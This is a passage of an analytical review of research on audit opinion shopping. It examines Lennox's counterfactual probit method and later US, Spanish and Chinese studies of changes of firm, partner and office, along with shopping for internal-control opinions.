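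The incoming auditor also has reason to be careful, because it faces lawsuits and damage to its reputation if it drops its predecessor's warning and the company then fails. Choi and colleagues found that going-concern opinions were more likely when the auditor had been with the company for a shorter time, other things being equal. If first-year caution explains this, a switch may make the opinion harsher at first even if the new auditor is more lenient in the long run.

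Desai and colleagues think they can detect opinion shopping from how often companies get repeat going-concern opinions after changing auditors. They studied 3,795 cases from 2004 to 2015 in which a US company was making losses and had more short-term debts than short-term assets. They report that a company with a going-concern opinion was significantly less likely to get another one if it changed auditors. They argue that the likelier explanation is that the new auditor was more lenient, since changing auditors doesn't improve a company's finances.

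Their estimates support a weaker claim. The figure they rely on measures how much less strongly last year's warning predicts this year's among switchers, and it is -0.50 on the scale of their model. But the same model has a separate figure for switching itself, +0.58, which raises the predicted chance of a warning. Both apply to a company that switches after a going-concern opinion, and they roughly cancel out before the model's further adjustments for the switcher's size and condition. What the two figures have in common with the counts from Choi and colleagues is that last year's opinion is a weaker guide to this year's when the auditor is new. One would expect that if some new auditors were more lenient, but also if new auditors simply disagreed with old ones in both directions. (Desai and colleagues also use a better test, which predicts the opinion each company would have received under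 either choice.)

### Who is in each group

Most companies that change auditors do so for reasons other than opinion shopping. *Auditor Changes and Opinion Shopping* (Rietberg, 1988) cites a trade newsletter's figures that about 70% of the companies that changed auditors in 1984 mentioned lower fees and better service. Mergers accounted for a fifth of that year's changes. Of the companies that switched between 1981 and 1984, 19% had recently received some kind of qualified opinion, and none of them gave it as the reason. That means little, since a company shopping for an opinion would be unlikely to say so, but the other 81% had no recent qualified opinion to escape.

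Some of the switches weren't the company's decision. Choi and colleagues identified 734 auditor resignations among their 2,524 changes, or 29%. When an auditor resigns because it considers a client too risky, the next auditor is likely to issue a warning too, so it is a mistake to count that company as one that shopped for a better opinion and failed.

The average for such a mixed group can easily hide a few shoppers. Suppose one in ten of the companies that switched after a going-concern opinion was shopping, and that shopping doubled its chance of a clean opinion from 16% to 32%. If the rest had the ordinary 16% chance, the rate for all switchers would be 17.6%, very close to the 17.9% in the table. A researcher who looks only at the average therefore can't tell whether no company shopped successfully or a minority did so very successfully. The close match doesn't show that one in ten was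 shopping, because chance would explain the figure just as well.

A less obvious problem is that companies can also shop for opinions by keeping their auditors. Imagine 50 companies with strict auditors and 50 similar ones with lenient auditors. The first 50 move to lenient auditors, and the other 50 stay because they know that any other firm would be stricter. All 100 now get lenient treatment. A researcher who compares switchers with stayers finds no difference and reports no sign of shopping, although all 100 companies chose their auditors for the opinion.

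Leaving out companies that kept their auditors doesn't solve this. Lennox, who developed the alternative method that later researchers use, found that doing so in a study of British companies led to the mistaken conclusion that no opinion shopping took place.

### What the comparison is still good for

The comparison does show that a company can't count on losing a going-concern opinion by changing auditors. More than four in five of the US companies that switched after such a warning got the same warning again. When a struggling borrower replaces its auditor, a lender shouldn't assume that the next report will be clean.

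Nearly one in six companies that kept their auditor after a warning received a clean opinion in the next report, so a clean opinion after a switch does not prove opinion shopping. Judging a particular case requires knowing what else changed during the year, such as whether the company raised money or renewed its loans. If nothing else changed, the new auditor's judgement becomes the more likely explanation, though that judgement may be honest.

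The higher rate of switching after modified opinions is also useful evidence, because it suggests that these opinions strain the relationship between a company and its auditor. But it doesn't show who ended the relationship or why. Managers may be looking for a more lenient auditor or may only be angry with their current one, and the auditor may have decided that the fee isn't worth the risk.

The comparison is more informative when researchers separate switches by the kind of auditor the company hired. *Do Spanish Firms Change Auditor to Avoid a Qualified Audit Report?* did this and found that companies with a qualified report were more likely than others to hire a lower-quality auditor. Whether they received another qualified report depended on the new auditor's quality. Companies under stricter outside supervision, by the stock-market regulator or, for financial firms, the central bank,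 were also less likely to receive a clean report after a switch.

These differences would disappear in an average over all switches. They fit opinion shopping better than the overall rates do, and they conflict with Chow and Rice's finding that American companies did not systematically seek audit firms that issued fewer qualified opinions. But companies that hire different kinds of auditors may also differ from each other. In Hong Kong, for example, Gul and colleagues found that small audit firms issued more qualified reports than large ones, and that large companies received fewer of them. The small firms may have been stricter, or they may have had weaker clients. We would need to know what opinions a large firm would have given the same companies to tell which explanation is right.

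## Estimating the opinion the other auditor would have given

Nobody can observe the opinion a company would have received from the auditor it didn't choose. Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, proposed estimating it from the audit opinions that thousands of companies received. The method predicts the opinion each company would have received from its old auditor and from a new one, then checks whether companies tend to choose the auditor predicted to give the more favorable opinion.

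*Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton, Persellin and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to theoretical work by Teoh (1992). Estimating the opinion the other auditor would have given also covers companies that shop by keeping their auditor, which a before-and-after comparison does not.

Most of the evidence that opinion shopping works comes from this method. That evidence is weaker than it looks, at least in the United States, because the predictions depend heavily on the previous year's opinion.

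### The three steps

The first step is a probit model, a standard way of estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each company a score, which rises with anything that makes a modified opinion more likely, and converts the score into a probability:

Pr(M = 1) = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁M₋₁ + γ₂X + γ₃D + γ₄(D × M₋₁) + γ₅(D × X))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | 1 if the company gets a modified opinion this year, 0 if it doesn't |
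| M₋₁ | The same for last year's opinion |
| D | 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and hired a new one, 0 if it kept its auditor |
| X | The company's condition: profitability, liquidity, debt, any default on its bonds, size, growth, and book value compared with market value |
| γ₀ to γ₅ | Numbers estimated from the data |
| Φ | The share of a bell curve that lies below a given score |

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a modified opinion, a score of 2 means about 98%, and a score of −2 means about 2%.

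The last three terms allow new auditors to differ from old ones. If γ₃, γ₄ and γ₅ were all zero, a company couldn't improve its opinion by switching auditors. Leaving γ₅ aside, a new auditor changes the score by γ₃ after a clean opinion and by γ₃ + γ₄ after a modified one, because D × M₋₁ equals 1 only for a company that had a modified opinion and then switched. The γ₅ terms let the change also depend on company characteristics such as size and profits.

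In the second step, the researcher estimates two probabilities of a modified opinion for every company, whether or not it actually switched auditors. Setting D to 0 gives P₀, the probability if the company keeps its auditor, and setting D to 1 gives P₁, the probability if it hires a new one. The predicted opinion difference is P₀ − P₁. When it is positive, the company can expect a lower chance of a modified opinion if it switches.

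The third step is another probit model, this time of the decision to dismiss the auditor:

Pr(D = 1) = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁(P₀ − P₁) + θ₂Z)

Z is a list of other things that might lead a company to change auditors, and it largely overlaps with X. If θ₁ is positive, companies dismiss their auditors more often when they stand to gain from it, and Lennox concludes that they shop for opinions successfully.

The sign is easy to misread when comparing papers. Newton et al. and Desai et al. subtract in the opposite order, P₁ − P₀, so a negative coefficient in their tables is evidence of shopping. Both also use a version that subtracts the raw scores without converting them to probabilities, and the main result of one of these papers does not hold in that version.

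### Britain, then the United States

Lennox first applied the method to British companies from 1988 to 1994. The companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if each had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors, which is consistent with successful opinion shopping.

This result conflicted with the earlier American studies. Shopping may have been rarer in the United States because companies there had to disclose auditor changes promptly, while British companies did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange. Alternatively, the American researchers may have used the wrong test. To find out which explanation was right, Lennox ran the new test on American data from 1996 to 1998.

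In the US sample, companies kept their auditor for the year in 18,445 cases and dismissed their auditor in 828 (4.3%). Lennox checked each change against the company's Form 8-K and excluded resignations, partings by mutual agreement, and cases where the two sides disagreed about who had ended the engagement. About 7% of the opinions (1,321) count as modified, including 1,175 going-concern opinions, 11 qualified opinions and 13 disclaimers. The rest are warnings about lawsuits and other matters that investors would probably dislike.

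In the opinion model, the estimates were 0.17 for γ₃ and −0.85 for γ₄. So after a clean opinion, a new auditor was slightly more likely than the old one to issue a modified opinion. After a modified opinion, the score changes by 0.17 − 0.85 = −0.68, so a new auditor was much less likely than the old one to issue another. The γ₅ terms were not statistically significant, and Lennox left them out of the predictions.

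In the dismissal model, θ₁ was 1.77, with a z-score of 6.69. (A z-score measures how far an estimate is from zero relative to its margin of error, and researchers usually treat values beyond about 2 as significant.) Lennox classed a dismissal as opinion shopping if P₀ exceeded P₁, and 142 of the 828 dismissals (17.1%) met this test.

Vinten's (2003) claim that "Now there is proof" is too strong, as working through the estimates for a couple of companies shows. The claim appears in *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, a review of a later published version.

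### Two companies

Companies A and B are invented, but the coefficients are from Lennox's US study. The model uses a company's rank in the sample instead of its raw figures, so a profitability of 0.3 means the company is more profitable than about 30% of the others.

| | Coefficient | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Modified opinion last year | 2.07 | 1 | 0 |
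| Profitability rank | −1.98 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Liquidity rank | −1.06 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Debt rank | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| In default on bonds | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Size rank | −1.60 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Growth rank | −0.34 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Book-to-market rank | 0.31 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Score if it keeps its auditor** | | 0.50 | −2.00 |
| **Score if it hires a new one** | | −0.18 | −1.83 |
| **Chance of a modified opinion if it keeps its auditor** | | 69% | 2.3% |
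| **Chance if it hires a new one** | | 43% | 3.4% |

Each company's score is the sum of its values after each is multiplied by its coefficient. Most of the gap between the two scores comes from last year's opinion, which accounts for 2.07 points. Differences in the companies' finances contribute much less.

Switching auditors would lower Company A's chance of a modified opinion by about 26 percentage points and raise Company B's by about one point.

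The dismissal model uses these differences to estimate the chance that a company dismisses its auditor. For a company with the average chance of 4.3%, a predicted gain of 26 points, like A's, raises it to about 10.5%, and a predicted loss of one point, like B's, lowers it to about 4.1%. So even among companies with a lot to gain, about nine in ten keep their auditor.

The predicted opinion difference measures how much a company stood to gain from changing auditors. It can help an investor decide which changes deserve a closer look, but a company that stood to gain may have changed auditors for some other reason.

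### Gains and losses nearly cancel

The 142 dismissals that Lennox classed as shopping lowered the chance of a modified opinion by 17.99 percentage points on average, while the other 686 raised it by 1.73 points. Companies in the first group would therefore get about 26 fewer modified opinions than if they had kept their auditors, and those in the second group about 12 more.

The net effect is about 14 fewer modified opinions among 828 companies, or 1.7 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so a researcher who looked at all the dismissals together would probably find no effect. Lennox says this is why earlier studies found no improvement in the opinions of companies that dismissed their auditors.

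This can't explain why the early studies that looked only at companies leaving their auditor after a modified opinion found no improvement. In Lennox's estimates, every such company gains by leaving, so no losses cancel the gains. If there was an improvement, those studies must have missed it for some other reason, perhaps because the companies that left were in worse condition.

### The 142 dismissals all followed a modified opinion

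The pattern in companies A and B holds across the whole US sample. Without the γ₅ terms, a change of auditor lowers a company's score by 0.68 if last year's opinion was modified and raises it by 0.17 if it was clean. So the predicted opinion difference is positive for every company that had a modified opinion last year and negative for every company that had a clean one. A company's profits, debts and size affect how large the difference is, but not its sign.

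The 142 "opinion shopping" dismissals are therefore just the ones that followed a modified opinion. Their average gain of 17.99 points isn't separate evidence either, because Lennox put a dismissal in this group only if its predicted gain was positive. The gain is a prediction from the model, so we can't tell from it how many of the 142 actually got a better opinion.

Some of these companies would have changed auditors anyway. Suppose that roughly 1,300 companies had a modified opinion the year before, about as many as in the current year. Then about 11% of them dismissed their auditor, compared with about 4% of companies with clean opinions. At the 4% rate, around 50 of the 142 would have done so without any special motive. Opinion shopping is only one explanation for the remaining 90 or so, which make up 11% of all dismissals. Managers may have been angry with the auditor, and companies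 in financial trouble change auditors more often.

The classification also misses companies that switched auditors in time to avoid a first warning. Their last opinion was clean, so Lennox's rule counts them among the 686 no matter how much they gained by switching. The 17.1% could therefore be too high or too low.

The rule works even less well for companies that keep their auditor. It treats keeping an auditor as opinion shopping whenever P₀ is no higher than P₁. With the US estimates, that includes every company that kept its auditor after a clean opinion, which is most of the 18,445. A large, profitable manufacturer would count as an opinion shopper even if its managers never considered another auditor.

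### Last year's opinion is missing from the dismissal model

Chow and Rice found that companies change auditors more often after a qualified opinion, but Lennox's dismissal model does not control for last year's opinion. The predicted opinion difference is positive only for companies that received a modified opinion last year, so its coefficient would probably be positive even if managers changed auditors only out of anger about that opinion, without considering the next one.

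There is a case for leaving out last year's opinion, because managers presumably judge their prospects with the current auditor mainly by that opinion. Holding it constant may therefore remove much of the behaviour under study.

Lennox's estimates from the opinion model also indicate that companies that left after a modified opinion received fewer modified opinions than similar companies that stayed, which Chow and Rice didn't find. The estimate, γ₄, is well beyond what chance would produce (z = −5.32). So the US study is fairly good evidence that leaving after a modified opinion helped, but much weaker evidence that companies left for that reason.

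### When the dismissals happened

Lennox also counted the days from each dismissal to the end of the year that the new auditor would report on. The dismissals classed as shopping came an average of 49 days before year-end, compared with 105 days for the others. The medians were 28 and 85 days.

Lennox offers three explanations. A company shopping for an opinion may wait until it is fairly sure its auditor will issue a modified one. It may want to leave the new auditor less time to find problems. Or it may need longer to find an auditor who will give the opinion it wants.

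All three are plausible, and the first fits how audits work, since an auditor's doubts about a loan or a large customer often become clear only late in the year. But the comparison is between companies that had a modified opinion last year and companies that didn't. Troubled companies often finish their accounts late, so they may also start looking for next year's auditor late. Schwartz and Soo (1996), whom Lennox cites, argued that companies changing auditors late in the year do so for negative reasons and take longer to report. Negative reasons include many things besides opinion shopping.

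The timing would be better evidence if late dismissals were concentrated among the companies that could expect to gain most from a new auditor, such as company A, but Lennox compares the two groups only as a whole.

### Did the new auditor cause the better opinion?

The claim that a company benefited from switching auditors depends on the opinion model, which can also be wrong. Suppose a company gets a going-concern opinion in March. In the summer, a wealthy investor promises in writing to cover its losses for the next two years and asks it to hire an audit firm the investor knows. The new firm gives a clean opinion. The old firm would have done the same, but the promise isn't in the profit, debt or liquidity figures, so the model predicts another going-concern opinion from the old firm and the switch appears to have helped.

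If many companies are like this, γ₄ will be too negative and the method will detect shopping where there was none. The error goes the other way if managers start shopping because of bad news that isn't in the figures yet, since the new auditor will look stricter than it is. We don't know which case is more common.

Predicting the opinions doesn't get around this, because the predictions rest on coefficients estimated from companies that chose whether to switch.

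A new auditor may also give a different opinion from the old one because it knows less about the company. *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure* (Lennox, 1998) studied British companies from 1987 to 1994 and found that managers used auditor changes to avoid qualified reports. It also found that changing auditors made reports less accurate, because new auditors were less well informed than established ones.

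If new auditors know less about a company, their opinions should match the previous auditor's less often. After a switch, fewer companies with a modified opinion would get another, and more companies with a clean opinion would get a modified one. The US estimates have the same pattern. A manager could still take advantage of this by switching auditors after a modified opinion, and investors would lose a warning even though the new auditor was neither lenient nor dishonest.

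### Lennox's checks

Lennox recognized that some of the companies that looked like opinion shoppers may have dismissed their auditors to save money. The dismissal model couldn't control for audit fees because companies didn't disclose them during those years. Companies gave a reason for 163 of the 828 dismissals, most often lower fees (55 companies). When Lennox excluded these 163, θ₁ fell only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.67. Lennox also found no significant correlation between the predicted opinion difference and whether a company gave a reason.

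This shows that the companies that admitted to cutting fees weren't producing the result. It can't rule out an effect from companies that cut fees without saying so, which may well have been the larger group.

Lennox also recoded or dropped the 82 opinions that were hardest to classify, and the conclusions held. Industry, year and the size of the outgoing or incoming audit firm made no difference. Lennox points out that the result for firm size could hide two opposite effects, because large firms may be stricter while the companies that hire them deserve fewer warnings.

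Lennox also found that audit committees were less likely to approve the dismissals classed as shopping, which suggests that committee members saw something different about these dismissals. But a committee would also know about the previous year's modified opinion, and might object to losing the auditor who gave it, whatever the managers' motive.

None of these checks adds last year's opinion to the dismissal model. The z-score of 6.69 is probably also somewhat too high, because the model treats the predicted opinion difference as known when it is an estimate.

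### The test on 2004 to 2015 data

Later researchers have used the same method and found opinion shopping in other places and periods. Choi and colleagues found it among the US companies they studied, and Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (*Opinion-shopping*, 2022) found it among Spanish companies that changed audit firms.

Desai and colleagues applied it to their sample of distressed US companies. Their coefficient on the opinion difference, with the sign reversed, was −1.171 (z = −8.45), and they concluded that companies succeed in shopping for clean opinions.

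That conclusion doesn't follow, because of the way they measured the difference. In their main test they subtracted the raw scores without converting them to probabilities. Their opinion model gives the result as:

Difference = 0.579 − 0.495 × (going-concern opinion last year) − 0.138 × (Big 4 auditor) − 0.082 × (size) + 0.013 × (bankruptcy risk) − 0.061 × (return on assets)

Their dismissal model, which they apply to auditor changes of every kind, includes separate variables for size, bankruptcy risk, return on assets and whether the auditor is a Big 4 firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC, the largest accounting firms). Once the model adjusts for these, all that remains of the difference is last year's opinion multiplied by −0.495. The coefficient on the difference must therefore be a rescaled coefficient on last year's opinion.

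They also ran the model with last year's opinion in place of the difference, and their results confirm that the two versions are the same regression. The coefficient on last year's opinion was 0.580, which equals −1.171 times −0.495. The z-scores differ only in sign, both versions fit the data equally well, and the coefficients on debt and cash flow match to the last printed digit.

The two versions contain the same single finding, which is that distressed companies change auditors more often after a going-concern opinion. The second version therefore does not help explain the first, although Desai and colleagues present it that way. The finding can also be reached without the method.

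The reported results are similar when probabilities are used, and when only dismissals are counted. With probabilities, the difference no longer matches last year's opinion exactly, so it could in principle contain other information. But last year's opinion still has a large influence on it.

The same arithmetic affects their finding that shopping is more common among companies that move to smaller audit firms. The coefficient was −1.254 for companies with a smaller auditor and −0.750 for those with a Big 4 auditor. Multiplied by −0.495, these become 0.62 and 0.37. So a going-concern opinion appears to be more closely linked to a change of auditor in the first group, which might have many explanations. (The Big 4 figure is also doubtful in itself. The published table marks it as significant but gives a z-score of −0.22, which would not be, so one of the two must be a misprint.)

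### Tests that could separate the motives

If managers are shopping for an opinion, companies near the borderline should be the most likely to switch auditors. A company that had a modified opinion last year and is now close to collapse, with a score of 2.5 on Lennox's scale, has a 99% chance of another modified opinion with its old auditor and a 97% chance with a new one, so switching would hardly help. Company A, which also had a modified opinion, would reduce its chance of another by 26 percentage points. Managers who are only angry about last year's opinion have no obvious reason to switch more often in A's position than in the other company's.

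A researcher could test this by adding last year's opinion to the dismissal model and checking whether dismissal still depends on the size of the predicted gain. Newton and colleagues ran a similar test on US clients of the Big 4 from 2005 to 2011, using a dismissal model that controlled for a going-concern opinion in the previous year. They found no sign that companies were shopping to avoid going-concern opinions.

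They did find such shopping in data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put audit committees in charge of hiring auditors, but they didn't publish those estimates. They suggest that companies came to care less about going-concern opinions after the law introduced internal-control opinions. A simpler explanation is that they had so few cases that even fairly common shopping would be hard to detect. Fewer than 1% of their observations had a going-concern opinion, and only 91 had one in the previous year.

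Their main test, on internal-control opinions, includes a check worth repeating for going-concern opinions. They separated the clients that stood to gain by leaving from those that stood to gain by staying, and tested each group separately. Among the clients that stood to gain by leaving, those with a larger predicted gain still dismissed their auditors more often. Among the others, the result depended on whether the test used raw scores or probabilities.

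Adding last year's opinion would solve only part of the problem. The predicted gain depends on the company's profits, debts and size, which also affect dismissals directly, so the test would rely heavily on the model having the correct functional form.

Auditor changes that companies didn't choose would help more. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors whatever their last opinion had been. Desai and colleagues started their data in 2004 to exclude those changes, which makes sense when looking for shoppers. For the opinion model, though, a researcher could use the forced changes to estimate how new auditors treat companies that had no say in whether to leave, then use that estimate to predict what companies that did have a choice stood to gain by switching.

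## Shopping inside one audit firm and for internal-control opinions

A company that gets a new audit partner or moves to another office of the same audit firm does not have to disclose the change under Item 304. Lennox's test does not detect these changes either, because it classifies the company as having kept its auditor.

Something like this happened at Enron. Carl Bass belonged to a small group at Arthur Andersen that settled the firm's position on hard accounting questions. According to *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016), Bass questioned some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off the account under pressure from Enron's managers.

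US investors can now look for such changes themselves. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner of each public-company audit on a PCAOB form that anyone can search, and the audit report gives the city of the office that issued it. A lead partner has to step down after five years in any case, so a departure after two years is more interesting than one after five. It may still have an innocent cause, such as retirement or a promotion, and the firm doesn't have to explain it. (In 2011 the PCAOB suggested that firms file an explanation when they replaced a partner for any reason other than rotation.)

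### Partners in China

Audit partners in China sign the reports they are responsible for, so researchers have a long record of which partner audited which company. Chen and colleagues used 11,919 observations from 1998 to 2012 and identified partners who left a client before reaching the mandatory rotation limit. They applied Lennox's method to changes of partner instead of changes of firm, and concluded that companies successfully shop for opinions by changing partners.

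They had chosen China partly because they expected to find this. Investors there have weak legal protection, and audit firms compete fiercely for clients and run little risk of lawsuits. Quality control inside the firms is also weak, so partners at the same firm can differ a good deal in how strict they are. Shopping within a firm requires such differences, because a company would gain nothing by swapping one partner for another who would give the same opinion.

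Partner-level shopping was more likely to succeed when the client was economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The first result is consistent with firms giving in to clients whose fees they depend on. The second probably has to do with liability. Partners can lose their own money over a bad audit, whereas a corporation's owners normally risk only what they put in, so partners have more reason to stop a colleague from giving in.

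These two results are more persuasive than the basic one. Anger about last year's opinion could explain why a manager wants a new partner, but not why the switch would work better at a corporation. However, corporations and partnerships may differ in other ways, such as size or the kind of client they attract.

Chen and colleagues also compared the partners' records and found that when a company's opinion improved after a change of partner, the incoming partner had been more willing to give clean opinions than the outgoing one. This does not prove shopping, because the same pattern would appear if firms assigned partners at random. In a firm with five strict partners and five lenient ones, for example, a borderline company with a strict partner gets a better opinion only if its next partner is lenient. Among companies whose opinions improved, the new partner would therefore nearly always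 be more lenient, even if nobody had asked for a change. The comparison does show that partners differ and that the difference affects opinions.

In an earlier conference version of the study, Chen and colleagues found that companies were more likely to lose the junior partner who ran the audit than the senior partner who reviewed it. They regard this as consistent with shopping, but junior partners may simply move around more.

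### Why the Spanish results differ

In Spain, Garcia Osma and colleagues used the same method and found that companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms but not by changing partners. They suggest that the features of an audit market that encourage shopping between firms may not encourage it within a firm.

In a 2016 version of the study, Garcia Osma and colleagues found signs of a "fresh eyes" effect when Spanish companies changed partners voluntarily, in which the new partner notices things the old one had stopped questioning. A company that asked for a new partner hoping for an easier audit might therefore get a harder one. The effect disappeared once Spain made partner rotation mandatory, perhaps because partners who know that a successor will soon review their files leave fewer problems to find.

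They also found that companies were more likely to change audit firms after an earlier attempt at shopping had failed. This helps explain an otherwise puzzling conclusion in the published version, that companies may prefer to shop at the partner level even though it doesn't seem to work. Asking for a new partner has few drawbacks, because the company keeps a firm that already knows its business and the request attracts no attention. If the firm refuses, or sends someone just as strict, the company can still leave.

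The firm's control over partner assignments may explain much of the gap between the two countries. A client can ask for a different partner, but the firm decides whether to make the change and whom to send. A firm that has consistent standards and fears lawsuits has little reason to send its most lenient partner to a client that complains about a warning. According to Chen and colleagues, Chinese firms had less consistent standards and less fear of lawsuits.

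The Spanish result doesn't rule out partner-level shopping altogether. If a few companies obtained lenient partners while many others got new partners who took a fresh look at their accounts, the two effects would offset each other and the average would show no effect.

### Moving to another office

In their working paper *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2017, revised 2019), Chen, Francis and Hou studied US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2017. Using Lennox's method, they found that companies avoided going-concern opinions by switching offices.

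They think this was mostly a good thing, because companies found offices that judged their condition more accurately, and the audits improved. They point out that successful shopping was more common among companies at low risk of bankruptcy, that these companies tended to choose offices with few Type I errors (false alarms), and that their later earnings quality was higher than that of companies whose shopping failed.

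Investors probably didn't need the warnings these companies avoided, because the companies had a low risk of bankruptcy. But the low risk is weak evidence about motive, because low-risk clients are also the safest for an office to indulge. They will probably survive, and then nobody sues. Measures of bankruptcy risk also rely on published information, so a company can look safe when its managers are withholding bad news.

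The finding about Type I errors is ambiguous in another way. An office can raise few false alarms because it judges well or because it is lenient and rarely warns anybody. The offices' Type II errors would distinguish between the two explanations. If the chosen offices also gave few clean opinions to companies that soon failed, they were probably better judges.

The earnings-quality comparison is between companies that shopped successfully and companies that didn't get the opinion they wanted. The unsuccessful companies may well have deserved the warning, and companies in real trouble often have worse accounts, so the successful group could look better even if the new office did nothing to improve its accounts. But this can't be the full explanation, because companies in China that shopped successfully through partners had lower earnings quality, so the two settings do seem to differ in some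 way.

The benign reading is plausible but unproven. Perhaps the best argument for it, which has little to do with these tests, is that a client moving between offices stays with the same firm, and that firm pays if the company collapses after a clean opinion. These payments can be very large in the United States, so the firm has a reason to keep troubled clients away from its lenient offices.

### Why a company would shop for an internal-control opinion

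An auditor's opinion on internal controls often depends on whether the auditor judges a flaw to be a material weakness or a less serious significant deficiency. A material weakness leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will enter the accounts and go uncorrected. If one remains at year-end, the auditor must give an adverse internal-control opinion. The auditor reports a significant deficiency privately to managers and the audit committee, and the published opinion stays clean.

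Suppose one employee can both add a new supplier to the system and pay it, but the auditor finds no false payments. Whether the employee's access is a material weakness depends on how likely a false payment is, how large it could be, and whether anyone would catch it in time. Careful auditors could disagree about this, so a company could shop for a favorable opinion.

Newton and colleagues argue that companies have more reason to shop for a favorable internal-control opinion than to shop to avoid a going-concern warning. Investors can usually see losses and loan defaults coming, but they have hardly any source of information about weak controls besides the report on them. Adverse internal-control opinions are also more common. During the years studied, about 6% of US companies large enough to need an internal-control opinion received an adverse one, and 2% received a going-concern opinion.

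There were also signs that auditors were too lenient on internal controls. By one count, reported material weaknesses fell from 629 in the first year of the requirement to 141 in 2011. Controls had improved, but PCAOB inspectors found that in 15% of the audits they examined over three years, the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls.

### What Newton and colleagues found

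Newton and colleagues' dismissal model covers 11,361 yearly observations, from 2005 to 2011, of US companies that had a Big 4 auditor the year before. The companies dismissed that auditor in 322 cases and hired another Big 4 firm in 197 of them, a mid-sized firm in 90 and a small one in 35. They left out auditor resignations and cities with fewer than three audit firms, where a company would have had little choice.

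They applied Lennox's method to the chance of an adverse internal-control opinion. The table gives the coefficients on the predicted gain from dismissing the auditor, with signs reversed so that a positive number is evidence of shopping.

| Dismissals included | Coefficient | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| All 322 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| The 197 moves to another Big 4 firm | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| Those in more competitive local markets | 1.69 | 3.74 |
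| Those in less competitive local markets | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| The 237 in the first half of the company's year | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| The 85 later in the year | 2.31 | 4.01 |

The overall effect is small. A company has, on average, a 2.8% chance of dismissing its auditor. That chance rises to about 3.5% if a new auditor would cut the risk of an adverse opinion by ten percentage points. Few companies had that much to gain. In three-quarters of the observations, the predicted gain was less than 0.3 points, and on average a change of auditor would have raised the risk by 2.5 points.

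The result also has a familiar weakness, which is that the dismissal model doesn't control for last year's internal-control opinion, even though companies dismissed their auditors more often after an adverse one. Unlike in Lennox's US study, the predicted gain here depends on many other things, including restatements and changes of chief executive, so it doesn't just reflect last year's opinion. But some of the effect may come from managers who were angry or wanted a fresh start. Newton and colleagues cite work by Ettredge and others, who found that companies with adverse internal-control opinions tended to replace their auditor with a better one, as a company would if it were trying to show investors that it was cleaning up.

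Looking at which firm a company switches to helps to tell these motives apart. When Newton and colleagues counted only moves from one Big 4 firm to another, the evidence of shopping became much weaker. The main result therefore depends heavily on companies that left the Big 4. Leaving is a good way to save money, but it isn't the obvious way to signal higher standards.

Newton and colleagues also looked at 1,124 cases in which a company's accounts later turned out to be wrong although nobody had reported a material weakness at the time. They found evidence of shopping in this group too, which suggests that auditors shouldn't have issued some of the clean opinions. The main result can't show this. The effect was about the same in 2005–2007 as in 2008–2011, so shopping can't explain why companies reported fewer weaknesses over time.

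### Competition between auditors, and late dismissals

Regulators have generally wanted more competition among audit firms, because a few large ones dominate the market. Newton and colleagues tested a possible drawback, which is that an auditor with a close rival nearby is easier to replace and may give in to a client sooner.

One of their measures of competition is the gap between the auditor's share of local audit fees and that of the firm closest to it in size. A firm with 30% of a city's fees and a rival at 29% faces strong competition, and a firm with 60% whose nearest rival has 15% faces much less. They also measured this gap within each industry, and used the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares and is higher when a few firms dominate. (Four equal firms give 0.25, about the median in their data.)

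By all three measures, they found shopping in the more competitive half of the sample and no clear sign of it in the other half. The contrast was weaker in other versions of the test. When they used raw scores instead of probabilities, they found evidence of shopping in both halves. When they let the effect rise gradually with competition, three of six tests were significant at the 5% level.

Competition seems to make opinion shopping easier, but this does not show that reducing competition would improve audits. Cities with many evenly matched audit firms attract different companies than other cities do, and the model's controls may not capture this difference.

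The evidence on timing is stronger. An auditor usually finds flaws in the design of controls in the second quarter, tests how the controls work in the third and fourth, and settles its opinion around year-end, so managers can't be confident that an adverse opinion is coming until fairly late. If companies shop for opinions, the predicted gain should affect late dismissals more than early ones, and it does. A ten-point predicted gain raises the average company's chance of a late dismissal from 0.8% to 1.4%, but its chance of an early one only from 2.1% to 2.3%. Late switchers were also more likely than early ones to leave the Big 4 (54% against 33%).

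There were only 85 late dismissals, and a late disagreement about controls could produce the same pattern without any shopping. It is still useful for investors to look for a company that has several comparable auditors in its city, drops its Big 4 firm in the autumn, hires a smaller one and reports effective controls a few months later.

### Partners and internal controls in China

*Partner-Level internal control opinion shopping and its economic consequences* (2023) found that companies in China successfully shop for internal-control opinions by changing partners within the same audit firm. China's internal-control reporting is similar to that of the United States.

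The companies that shopped for opinions had lower earnings quality and more "tunnelling", in which controlling shareholders move money or assets out of the company for their own benefit. They were slow to repair their control weaknesses, and regulators were more likely to punish them. They tended to pay higher audit fees. Chief executives close to retirement were more likely to shop, possibly because the consequences would fall on their successors.

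Choi and colleagues would expect both higher fees and worse accounts if the auditor had compromised its independence. A risky client would also pay more for an honest audit, so the fees alone are weak evidence. The sanctions are harder to dismiss than the results of an accruals model. Taken together, the findings fit a harmful kind of shopping much better than a search for a partner with a different view.

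Investors apparently didn't notice. Share prices reacted to these companies' earnings announcements in much the same way as to other companies'.

### Which US companies still need the opinion

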